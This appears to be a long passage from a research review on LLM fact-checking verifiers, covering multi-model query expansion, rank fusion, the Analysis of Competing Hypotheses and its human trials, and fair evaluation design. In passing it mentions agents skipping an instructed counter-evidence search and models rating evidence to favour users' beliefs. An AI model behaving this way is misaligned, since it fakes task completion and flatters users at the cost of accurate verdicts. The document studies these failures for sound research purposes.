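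A second experiment helps rule out the explanation that several models do better because they write more text. In *Automatic In-Domain Exemplar Construction and LLM-Based Refinement of Multi-LLM Expansions*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) combined expansions from Qwen and Llama. On a web-search collection, doubling the maximum length of Qwen's expansion lowered the score from 58.7 to 54.3, while merging the two models' expansions raised it to 62.9.

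On SciFact, the share of relevant documents in the first 100 results rose from 94.0% with Qwen alone to 94.6% when the system joined the two models' expansions, and to 95.6% when another model call merged them. Most of the gain came from the merging step. Li and colleagues did not try two samples from Qwen either, so neither experiment shows that adding a second model is better than taking a second sample from the first.

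Merging also has a drawback for a verifier. If only one of three models suggests searching for City A's new metro line, the merging model may drop the suggestion as off-topic, while separate searches would keep it.

#### More queries from one model

A single model can also write several different queries. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, whose four-agent system the previous section described, tested between one and five queries per statement. On claims that require two linked facts, F1 rose from 0.472 with one query to 0.600 with three, then fell to 0.538 with five. The researchers suggest that the later queries were redundant or noisy, though harder claims sometimes still benefited from a fourth or fifth.

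The samples were small, so the drop after three queries could be partly due to chance. Still, a system that replaced one query from one model with three queries from three models could improve this much from the extra queries alone.

#### Different search engines

Changing the search engine can turn up documents that no rewording of the query would find. Amani and colleagues found that the four assistants receive very different search results. Pages from Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. The Chinese social media site Xiaohongshu was prominent only in DeepSeek's. The number of results per query also varied, from about 5 for DeepSeek to 14 for ChatGPT.

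Some of this difference could be because each assistant's users asked different questions, but the engines also favoured different sites when the researchers gave all four providers' models the same 1,000 prompts. The researchers did not measure whether combining the engines would find more relevant documents or improve verdicts. Missing a site may even help if its pages are mostly rumours.

In the earlier example, suppose a second collection holds half of the documents missing from the first index, and queries work equally well on both. Two queries sent to both collections would miss 16% of decisive documents (0.125 + 0.875 × 0.04), while ten queries sent only to the first would still miss 25%. For City A, searching the council's own data archive is probably a better use of the budget than sending another model's query to the same web index.

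### Shared errors and shared queries

Many studies have measured how alike language models are, but mostly by comparing their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models tended to be more alike, even when they came from different companies.

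The overlap was higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

None of these numbers can serve as r in the formula. The 60% figure covers only cases where both models had already failed, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together. Some of the agreement also comes from the questions, since a question may have one wrong option that almost every model picks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair's agreement with that of other models on the same question.

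Two models' search queries may be more or less alike than their answers. Models that would give the same wrong answer about City A could still word their searches differently, and one of them could find the traffic counts. It is also possible that both models copy the claim into the search box, even if they would have given different answers.

The closest evidence on wording comes from *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), in which 21 models named words beginning with a given letter. When two models were compared, on average 74% of the words in the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one, and combining models added little variety. Research reviewed in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) shows that different people looking for the same information write queries that retrieve substantially different documents. Rewording a query can therefore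 change which documents a search finds, but several models may vary the wording less than several people would.

In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But a search can pool documents instead of taking a vote, so one good query is enough to find the evidence, provided that the next step keeps it.

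### How rank fusion can bury the evidence

A system with several lists of results has to decide which documents the judge will read. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a document points for each list it appears in:

Score = sum of 1 / (k + rank in each list)

The constant k is usually 60, so a document ranked first in one list and absent from the others scores 1/61, or about 0.016, while a document ranked tenth in two lists scores 2/70, or about 0.029. If only one model searches for City A's roadside counts, its top result will rank below any copy of the press release that appears tenth in two other models' results.

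Rank fusion treats agreement between searches as a sign of relevance. That is reasonable for many searches, but searches about a contested claim may agree because they all repeated the claim's wording.

Le and colleagues compared three ways to choose passages from their pool: rank fusion, counting how many lists contained each passage, and having a model grade each passage's relevance. On the group of five collections that includes SciFact, rank fusion and counting, which both rely on agreement between lists, averaged 0.533. An existing method that started only from the original query's results scored 0.534, so the extra queries didn't help either method there. Grading raised the average to 0.551. On the web-search collections, rank fusion did slightly better than the existing method, scoring 0.562 compared with 0.549.

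Grading documents by their relevance to the claim may still favour those that share its wording. A verifier could instead grade them against a neutral question, or always keep the top result of each query.

### What the extra queries cost

Only roughly one in 23 passages in the SciFact pool was relevant. Either the judge reads the other 22, or another model has to filter them out, which took one call per passage in Le and colleagues' system. Queries from several models may also find reworded copies of the same press release, which a judge can mistake for independent support.

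False alarms also accumulate with more queries, as they do with FVA-RAG's extra passages. If each query independently has a 10% chance of returning a misleading objection to a true claim, the chance of getting at least one rises to 27% with three queries, an increase of 17 points. In the incomplete-index example, the two extra queries raise the chance of finding the decisive document by only 14 points, from 60% to 74%.

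A good judge will dismiss many of the misleading objections, and queries that search the same index will often return the same ones, so the real increase should be smaller than 17 points. But when most incoming claims are true, even a small increase can outweigh the benefit.

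## Does the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses reduce confirmation bias?

Queries from several models can still all concern the same explanation. In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), an analyst lists several explanations, then compares each item of evidence with all of them. This is meant to help the analyst notice when evidence that seems to support a favourite explanation fits its rivals just as well.

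Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, published the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in 1999. He thought analysts often settled on a hypothesis because they had found support for it, and then held on to it after that support had been discredited. American and British government handbooks recommend ACH to analysts, though it became popular well before anyone had tested it properly.

### The steps of the method

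Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, describe a procedure that comes down to seven steps:

1. List hypotheses that are mutually exclusive (only one can be true) and that together cover every possibility.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work along each row, rating the item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Many versions also rate the item's credibility and relevance.
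4. Remove items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they can't help to choose between them.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column and ignore the consistent ones. The hypothesis with the lowest total is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if an important item or assumption were wrong.
7. Name future observations that would support or undermine the conclusion.

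The fifth step reflects Heuer's view that evidence can disprove a hypothesis but can't confirm it.

The small matrix below covers City A and adds two invented facts to the earlier example: the charge began in January 2019, and the metro line opened that September.

| Evidence | The charge cut traffic | The metro line cut traffic | A new counting method made traffic look lower | Traffic did not fall, even in the counts |
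|---|---|---|---|---|
| A press release reports 30% fewer private cars in the morning peak | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Roadside counters show 12% less total traffic | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The city used the same counters and method throughout | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The counts began to fall in January | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
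| **Inconsistent ratings** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **2** |

The 30% claim comes from the press release, but the release fits all four hypotheses, since fewer private cars could drive in the morning peak without total traffic falling. An analyst would therefore remove it at step 4. The dates are much more useful because they count against the metro line as the cause of the first fall.

The charge ranks highest of the four hypotheses, but the claim that it cut traffic by 30% is still false. None of the hypotheses concerns the size of the fall, so the matrix can't test that part of the claim. A verifier would need a second set of hypotheses, such as a fall of about 30%, a fall of about 12% and no fall. The charge and the metro line could also both have reduced traffic, so the first two hypotheses are not mutually exclusive.

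### Why counting inconsistencies can give the wrong answer

Suppose there are two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and four independent items of evidence. An analyst marks each item as inconsistent with whichever hypothesis makes it less likely.

| Item | Probability if H1 is true | Probability if H2 is true | Marked inconsistent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.6 | H1 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.6 | H1 |
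| Third | 0.4 | 0.6 | H1 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.01 | H2 |

H1 has three marks against it and H2 has one, so an unweighted count rejects H1. The likelihood ratio gives the opposite answer:

(0.4 / 0.6)³ × (0.5 / 0.01) = 0.296 × 50 ≈ 14.8

The evidence favours H1 by about 15 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally likely initially, H1 now has a probability of about 94%. The first three items are only slightly less likely under H1 than under H2, while the fourth would be very unlikely under H2.

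Giving extra weight to strong inconsistencies helps only if the weight is large enough. If "very inconsistent" counted double, H1 would still lose by three points to two. To match the likelihood ratios, the fourth item would have to count almost ten times as much as each of the others (ln 50 / ln 1.5 ≈ 9.6).

An analyst who followed step 4 strictly might remove the three weak items and reach the right answer. But Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH has no clear criteria for judging how diagnostic an item is, meaning how well it separates the hypotheses, so two analysts could follow the steps and keep different items.

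A weakness of likelihoods is that someone has to estimate them. If the fourth item's probability under H2 were really 0.1 instead of 0.01, the ratio would fall from 14.8 to about 1.5. Coarse ratings avoid that false precision, but they treat weak and strong evidence much alike.

The count also leaves out base rates, which are the probabilities of the hypotheses before any evidence. It also favours explanations that nobody has written about. If a verifier lists "drivers changed their habits for some other reason" as a fifth hypothesis for City A, it may find no document that contradicts it. The charge, which hundreds of articles discuss, will probably collect a few inconsistent ratings even if it was the real cause. The verifier would then prefer the other explanation and reject a true claim.

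#### Copied evidence

Each row in the matrix looks like a separate piece of evidence, even when it isn't. Suppose the two hypotheses are that total traffic fell by 30% and that it fell by 12%. Ten news articles that repeat the 30% figure from a press release seem to contradict the 12% hypothesis, while the counter data contradict the 30% hypothesis. If each article has its own row, the correct hypothesis, 12%, ranks lower because it has ten marks against it and the other has one.

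People who use ACH can mistake overlapping evidence for independent evidence. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment they ran with Irwin, in which participants rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious made the error worse.

#### Missing hypotheses

The method ranks only the hypotheses on the list. If the analyst in City A never thinks of the metro line, the charge may look like the only plausible explanation, and the arithmetic will not show that a hypothesis is missing.

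A common reasoning error makes incomplete lists of hypotheses more harmful. *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation* reports three experiments, with 49, 193 and 201 participants, in which people assumed that evidence supports neither of two hypotheses if both predict it equally well. This assumption is correct only if exactly one of the two hypotheses must be true.

Suppose three explanations for the fall in traffic are equally likely: the charge, the metro line and higher fuel prices. A new item of evidence has a probability of 0.8 under each of the first two and 0.2 under the third. It raises the probability of the charge and of the metro line from 33% to 44% each, and lowers that of fuel prices to 11%. If fuel prices were missing from the matrix, the analyst would discard the item at step 4 because it fits both remaining explanations equally well.

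### Trials with people

In the first experiment on ACH, published by Folker in 1999, intelligence analysts who used the method did better on one problem but not on another.

#### The explosion on the USS *Iowa*

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested ACH on a problem with far more evidence. They worked with MITRE, an American research organisation, and published a journal version in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. Their 24 participants, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, judged what caused the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The three hypotheses were that a crew member rammed the powder in too hard, that friction caused a spark, and that the gun captain planted a device.

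The participants all read the same 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the hypotheses after each round. Twelve took a tutorial on ACH and filled in a matrix as they read. The other twelve filled in the matrix only at the end.

The researchers measured bias as the correlation between a participant's confidence in a hypothesis after one round and how strongly the participant rated the next round's evidence as supporting it. Everyone read the same evidence, so a fair reader's ratings should not depend on their earlier beliefs.

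| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 (12 people) | 0.36 (12 people) |
| No analysis experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Analysis experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

Only the difference for inexperienced participants was statistically significant. That difference is large, but it comes from 12 people, and the test treated each person's nine observations as if they were independent, so the evidence is weaker than the significance test suggests.

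The experiment is more informative about the form the bias takes. Participants mistook evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. They mostly recognised whether an item supported or contradicted a hypothesis, but gave it more weight when it agreed with their own view. A verifier with the same bias would summarise the City A traffic counts correctly and still base its verdict on the press release.

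ACH did not clearly help people change their minds. By the researchers' ratings, the early evidence favoured the ramming and planted-device hypotheses, while the complete set favoured friction. After the last round, both groups still gave ramming the most points on average. The group using ACH averaged 36.4 points for ramming and 31.6 for friction, compared with 42.8 and 28.5 in the group without it. The shift towards friction did not differ significantly between the groups. Nobody has established the cause of the explosion, so the experiment couldn't show whether ACH made anyone more accurate.

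#### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two equal groups and gave them a task with a calculable answer. One group had half a day of training in ACH and was told to use it. The other had no such training and could use any method.

The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and how common each was in each tribe. Assuming the facts are independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that he was from the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

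| Result | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
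| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |

Some of the control group's totals are smaller because not everyone gave answers that the researchers could score.

ACH made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate. About a third of each group chose the right tribe, not much better than the quarter expected from guessing. The differences in the last two rows of the table are not statistically significant.

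Base-rate neglect may explain part of this. Acanda makes up 5% of the population and Conda 30%. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows that the 12 facts fit Acanda and Conda about equally well (8/5 = 1.6 and 46/30 ≈ 1.5). Only the base rates clearly favor Conda over Acanda, and hardly anyone in the ACH group used them.

Most of the trained analysts also disregarded the method's central rule, which is to rely on inconsistent evidence alone. Only five of the 25 followed it, while 19 also used consistent evidence, as most of the control group did. Sixteen people in the control group drew a matrix without being told to, so the study was partly comparing the prescribed matrix with ones people made on their own.

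After the task, the same analysts also gave numerical probabilities for the tribes. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported in 2018 that the ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate. Coherent probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive hypotheses add up to 100%.

#### Uncertain evidence

Real evidence rarely comes with exact frequencies, so Karvetski and Mandel ran a test with vaguer information. They randomly assigned 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to use ACH or no particular technique. In each of six cases, they judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check that described one of these as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with reliability ratings.

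Before judging the cases, each person said what probability these words and ratings conveyed. The researchers could then compare each person's judgments with those implied by that person's own interpretation of the evidence.

In one case, the background check and a source of unknown reliability both point to a street artist, while a source rated completely reliable says that the suspect is a gang member. Suppose a participant takes the background check's "likely" to mean 75% and thinks that the first source is right 55% of the time and the second 95%. Bayes' theorem then gives an 84% chance that the suspect is a gang member. An unweighted count of inconsistencies would favour the street artist, because two pieces of evidence are inconsistent with the gang member and only one with the street artist.

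The experiment used a version of ACH that weighted evidence by credibility and relevance, but the ACH group did no better than the control group on any of several tests of coherence. Participants in both groups gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, judged equivalent cases differently and changed their beliefs too little in response to the evidence. The ACH group also treated evidence that favoured neither side as if it favoured one. The participants were not analysts and had only brief instructions, and coherence is only an indirect guide to accuracy.

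Karvetski and Mandel summarise two other experiments. In Whitesmith's 2019 study of an intelligence scenario, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received evidence. In their experiment with Irwin, people's probabilities were less coherent after they used ACH than before, and averages of several people's judgments were less accurate.

#### Turning the matrix on its side

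The layout of the matrix may also matter. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 people the same information either as the usual ACH matrix, as a matrix with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns, or as a paragraph of text for each hypothesis.

Participants chose between two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence that the researchers had already rated. Someone who looked only at consistent evidence would choose the first hypothesis, while someone who gave proper attention to inconsistent evidence would choose the second. Participants who saw the hypotheses in rows were significantly more likely to choose the second than the first. Neither the ACH layout nor the paragraphs produced that benefit. In all three groups, about three-quarters of the participants whose answers the researchers could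 assess responded to a change in the credibility of the evidence.

A possible reason is that people read along rows. With hypotheses in rows, they can take in everything about one hypothesis before moving to the next, but with the ACH layout, they have to keep a running tally for all the hypotheses at once. However, the result comes from a single task, with mostly young women at one British university, and the study tested only the layout, not the whole method.

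The same paper questions how common the original problem is. In a second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets all saw the ACH layout. About two-thirds balanced consistent and inconsistent evidence, and about one in five relied on consistent evidence alone. Nine followed ACH's own rule and relied only on inconsistent evidence. Just three of those nine took account of changes in credibility, compared with nearly all of those who balanced the two kinds of evidence.

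### How defenders of ACH can reply

Heuer argued in 2005 that techniques like ACH were almost certain to do no harm and would probably do some good. The studies of coherence are evidence against the claim that they do no harm, but they don't show that ACH makes conclusions much less accurate, since most comparisons of accuracy found no clear difference.

A second defence is that puzzles about tribes have little in common with intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder, with unreliable sources and missing information, so a method that fails on a simple task is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. That is a reasonable reply about weighing evidence. But the task gave the analysts all four hypotheses, and 48 of the 50 considered them all, so it couldn't show whether ACH prompts people to think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which may be its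 most useful effect. Two small studies by Kretz and colleagues counted the hypotheses people generated, and ACH users did not consistently generate more than users of other techniques.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the scoring rule, so defenders can also rightly say that the trials tested ACH as people misuse it. But that rule gives the wrong answer in the example with four items. Following it strictly would have fixed some errors and introduced others.

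A matrix might still be useful as a record of the reasoning, especially for a team whose members disagree. The record is reliable only if the conclusion follows from it, and nine of the 25 analysts reached conclusions that didn't follow from their matrices. Evidence on teams is scarce. Convertino and colleagues found confirmation bias in every group they studied, but all the groups used a shared version of ACH, so the study can't show whether the bias would have been worse without it.

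### What happens when a language model uses ACH

A direct test would compare a language model's verdicts after a plain prompt with its verdicts after it fills in the matrix or searches once for each hypothesis. No such test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

The closest comparison tests ACH as one of 12 techniques borrowed from intelligence analysis. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assembled 988 cases from scientific papers, accident reports and similar documents, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. In the baseline, a model answered in a single pass. In the other mode, it could choose from the 12 techniques and apply several in sequence.

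The results varied widely between models. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60, while the 15 models' baseline ratings spanned more than 360 points. The techniques did not consistently help strong models more or less than weak ones. One failure, which the researchers call "candidate compression", suggests that the techniques left some models with a narrower set of hypotheses, which would defeat the purpose of ACH.

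The ratings come from another model that compared pairs of answers, and its overall ranking agreed closely with human experts' ranking. But the ratings measure how good the hypotheses were, and a verifier also has to reach the right verdict. Zhong and colleagues did not test ACH separately from the other 11 techniques. Applying a sequence of techniques also takes more model calls than a single pass.

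Other systems help an analyst compare hypotheses without using ACH's scoring. With *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst writes competing judgments, and a language model helps compare them with a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it with example scenarios and expert feedback, which can show whether it is usable but not whether it reduces bias.

*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) gave models such as GPT-4 a memory that grouped reports into separate investigation threads, to keep several lines of enquiry open. On three training exercises for intelligence analysts, the system was somewhat better than simple clustering at picking out the relevant reports, but its reasoning remained superficial. It also built its final account from the largest thread. This is close to the reverse of ACH, because it favours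 the story with the most material behind it, even though that material could all be copies of one press release. The models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

#### Which human failures would carry over?

A model doesn't get tired when filling in a long matrix. A program can also prevent some of the lapses seen in the trials by requiring a rating in every cell, calculating the totals and basing the verdict on them. A model that writes its own verdict could still contradict its matrix, much as a model contradicted its own reasoning in the Labor Day case.

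Models too can skip steps that are only instructions. SkillCheck's agent, for example, could skip its counter-evidence search. A model could also nominally complete the first step of ACH by listing the favoured hypothesis and three weak alternatives.

Errors of judgment are more likely to remain. Naphade found that rewordings of a single source can sway a model, so a model may well enter ten copies of one press release in the matrix as separate rows of evidence. It may also rate the cells to favour the user's beliefs. Models trained on similar text may all omit the same hypothesis, even if many of them contribute to the list.

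Blinding could make the ratings fairer. A program could give each row to a fresh model, with the hypotheses in random order and no sign of which one is the claim under test. The model would still compare the item with every hypothesis, as working along rows is meant to ensure, but it would not see earlier ratings. With 12 items of evidence and four hypotheses, this takes 12 calls, while rating each pair separately takes 48. This design is based on the evidence on blinding and separate judges, but it needs its own trial.

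The program could also prompt for likelihoods and multiply them, which would avoid the error in the four-item example. It would need to group dependent sources before multiplying, and to test how much the answer depends on any one extreme estimate.

### Searching for evidence that separates the hypotheses

The human trials mostly tested how people weigh evidence that someone else has collected. For a verifier with search tools, ACH may be more useful for changing which queries it runs. A refutation-seeking query looks for evidence against one hypothesis. Running one search per hypothesis is more balanced, but each search may just return sources that support that hypothesis. A discriminating query looks for a fact that would be expected under some hypotheses but not others.

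| Hypotheses to separate | What they disagree about | Query |
|---|---|---|
| The charge or the metro line | When the fall began | "City A monthly traffic counts 2018 2019" |
| A real fall or a new counting method | Whether the counters changed | "City A traffic counter replacement 2019" |
| A fall of 30% or of 12% | Which vehicles and hours the figure covers | "City A total daily traffic all vehicles 2018 2020" |

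None of these queries contains words such as "failed" or "debunked", and the documents each one returns could support the claim or undermine it.

Information gain is one way to measure a query's value in advance. It is the amount by which a result is expected to reduce uncertainty, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

Information gain = uncertainty before the search − average uncertainty after it

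Dhami and colleagues used this measure to check how well analysts had ranked their evidence. It can also rank queries before a verifier runs them.

Suppose the charge and the metro line are equally likely explanations for the fall, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the verifier searched for criticism of the charge, it would find some with probability 0.90 if the charge caused the fall and 0.95 if the metro line did, because almost every charge has critics. The expected information gain is only about 0.007 bits. The verifier could instead look up the monthly counts. If the probability that they show a fall before September is 0.9 under the charge explanation and 0.1 under the metro line explanation, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits, roughly 80 times as much.

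The monthly counts may be hard to find. Even if the search had only a 40% chance of returning them, and gave no information otherwise, its expected gain would be about 0.21 bits. The calculation depends on guesses about what each explanation predicts, and a model's guesses may be poor. But the two queries differ so much in expected gain that rough guesses would be enough to choose the right one.

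A verifier could apply the idea without any arithmetic. Before each search, it would write down what it expects to find under each hypothesis, and drop the query if the expectations were the same. This also guards against favoring an explanation because nobody has written about it. The verifier can't test a hypothesis that predicts nothing in particular, so it should not count that hypothesis as having survived a test.

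It is doubtful that ACH itself leads people to search in this way. In a 2020 trial by Maegherman and colleagues, 191 law students read about a criminal suspect and chose which further evidence to collect. One group had training in ACH, and the other received only information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could weaken the case against the suspect than could strengthen it, and ended with similar views of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

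## How can these designs be tested fairly?

A verifier that searches for refutations usually also runs more queries, reads more documents and makes another model call. If it becomes more accurate, the refuting queries may not be the reason. A fair test changes one feature at a time, gives every version the same budget, and counts errors on true and false claims separately.

### Controls with the same budget

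Two controls help show where a gain comes from. In a neutral second search, the extra queries don't target a particular answer, and the judge reads as many documents as in the version that searches for counter-evidence. In a second look without search, the model reconsiders its answer using the documents it already has. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| Version | Accuracy | What could explain the gain over the row above |
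|---|---|---|
| One search, one verdict | 70% | – |
| Second look at the same documents | 72% | Reconsidering the answer |
| Neutral second search, then a second look | 75% | More documents |
| Refuting second search, then a second look | 76% | The refuting queries |

Without the controls in the two middle rows, a researcher might credit the refuting queries with six points instead of one. CounterRefine's ablation included both controls, but it used questions on which a second search could find little new information.

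Giving each system the same search limit doesn't ensure that they run the same number of searches. In the experiments by Pagadala and colleagues, Qwen3.5 ran about half as many searches when the decisive passage was already in its prompt. Researchers can require a fixed number of searches, or at least report how many each version ran. They should also give each version about the same amount of text. When Pagadala and colleagues compared informative passages with uninformative ones, they kept the lengths of the two sets within 10% of each other.

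Random variation between runs can also look like an effect. In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with two methods that could search again, and found 22 cases where the verdict changed between correct and incorrect. In 21 of them, the judge had received exactly the same request as after the single search, so new evidence can't explain the change. They could tell only because they had saved what the judge read. Running the baseline twice measures this variation directly.

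### A known mix of true and false claims

Test sets drawn from published fact-checks contain few true claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 39 fact-checking organisations rated 8% of about 116,000 claims true, or 11% including "mostly true".

On such a set, an overall accuracy figure can hide large changes. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims from memory, then repeated the test with names, places and dates hidden. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42.1% to 13.1%, while the share of false claims that it rejected rose from 84.6% to 93.7%. The smaller rise offset most of the larger fall because about two-thirds of the claims were false.

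Researchers should report the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims rejected. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class, is also useful. For example, the verifier that Pavlíček and colleagues tested had 65.0% accuracy on AVeriTeC but only 57.6% balanced accuracy. But balanced accuracy can't show whether a design catches more false claims by rejecting more true ones.

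A test with equal numbers of true and false claims measures both rates about equally well. A designer can then put those rates into the earlier break-even formula, using the mix of claims that the verifier will check in practice.

The true claims in a test should be as hard to judge as the false ones. Test designers can write pairs of claims that differ in a single detail, such as a 12% and a 30% fall in City A's traffic. But a newly invented false figure has no press release or copied articles behind it, so it won't mislead a search the way a real rumour does. A good test would include both invented pairs and claims that people have made.

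### Synthetic worlds, frozen collections and live search

The choice of documents involves a trade-off between control and realism.

| Setting | Example | What it controls | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds | The right answer, every document and what the model could remember | The length, ambiguity and mixed quality of real pages |
| Frozen web collection | *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) | The documents and the search tool | New pages, and any page the builders didn't save |
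| Live search | CounterRefine on SimpleQA | The questions and the system's own settings | Repeatable results and control over leaked answers |

Synthetic worlds let researchers check that a task is solvable. When Xiao and Yu gave a model only the documents that supported the right answer, it answered correctly in every world. But generated text can contain unintended clues. In the worlds used to test planted beliefs, another model could tell documents supporting the right author from those supporting the wrong one in 93% of pairs, without seeing the question. An agent might therefore react to a document's style as well as its content.

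BrowseComp-Plus has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People verified the relevant documents, and the collection also contains "hard negatives", which look relevant but aren't. Because the collection doesn't change, Pagadala and colleagues could move the right document to the top of the results and measure the effect.

A frozen collection may lack the page needed to settle a claim. Pavlíček and colleagues report that, of the 99 AVeriTeC claims whose annotators cited web pages, only 39 had every cited page in their collection and 33 had none. The choice of pages can also favour one design. If the builders saved only the results of searching in the claim's own words, searching for refuting evidence would turn up little new. FVA-RAG's enriched collection included the results of refuting queries, but it would be fairer to pool the results of every design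 under test.

Huang and Deng used OpenAI's web search service to test CounterRefine, so the system could find any page the service indexed. But a search company can change its index or ranking at any time, and the published results come from single runs. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, notes that a changing, opaque search service makes controlled comparison difficult. Researchers can reduce the problem by running all versions of a system on a claim at about the same time and saving every page retrieved.

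### When the test gives away the answer

An agent searching the live web can find the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes web addresses that reveal a benchmark's name or a question's identifier, pages that reveal the question's context, and pages that contain the question and its answer.

In fact-checking, the most obvious source of leaked answers is a published fact-check of the same claim. Frozen datasets can also contain such fact-checks. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) acknowledges that some evidence in its dataset from the fact-checking site PolitiFact includes the fact-checker's analysis or even the label.

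These leaks help some designs more than others. A search for "City A congestion charge 30% debunked" is more likely to find a published fact-check than a neutral question about traffic is. The refuting design could therefore score higher because it finds more fact-checks. Finding them is useful when they exist, but the higher score doesn't show how the design would perform on a claim that nobody has checked.

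*Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known fact-checking sites and any search snippet with words such as "fact-check" or "debunk". This left 667 claims without evidence. Keyword filtering may also put refuting queries at a disadvantage by removing independent reports that happen to use those words. *RAEGNet* (2026) adds a second filter that uses a language model to find pages that give a verdict less explicitly. The filter keeps facts that emerged after the claim, because a later fact-check could legitimately use them.

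Whether a test should include evidence published after the claim depends on when the verifier will be used. Lu and Setiawan removed fact-checking sites from the evidence, then compared results using all the remaining evidence with results using only what they could date to before the claim. On 2,513 AVeriTeC claims, Qwen3-14B scored 84.4% with all the remaining evidence and 78.2% with only the earlier evidence, a gap of 6.3 points before rounding.

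Much of that gap came from missing evidence. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no evidence they could date to before the claim, so the model had no documents to read. For the rest, the gap was 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight. On another benchmark, QuanTemp++, the gap was close to zero because little of the retrieved evidence was published after the claims.

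#### What the model already remembers

The same model scored 75.3% on the AVeriTeC claims with no evidence. Because a verifier can be right without finding anything useful, any evaluation on real claims should include a test without search.

Some of this success may come from news outcomes the model memorized in training. Fewer true claims were accepted when Lu and Setiawan hid the names, and they attribute most of that drop to the loss of such memories. To check this, they repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended before nearly all the events, and it accepted more true claims once the names were hidden. But GPT-2-XL is a much weaker model, and hiding the names also made some claims impossible to judge, such as a claim that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine.

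Claims about events after a model's training avoid this problem because the model can't judge them from memory. Another option is to use only questions that the model gets wrong from memory, as Pagadala and colleagues did. But this excludes questions the model first answers correctly, so it can't show how often a search for counter-evidence would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Testing the remedies together

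A factorial design tests every combination of several features. For the remedies in question, three features would give twelve versions:

- **Query direction:** neutral, refuting or two-sided.
- **What the searcher sees:** the full claim and draft answer, or a blinded version.
- **Judge:** the agent that searched, or a fresh model call.

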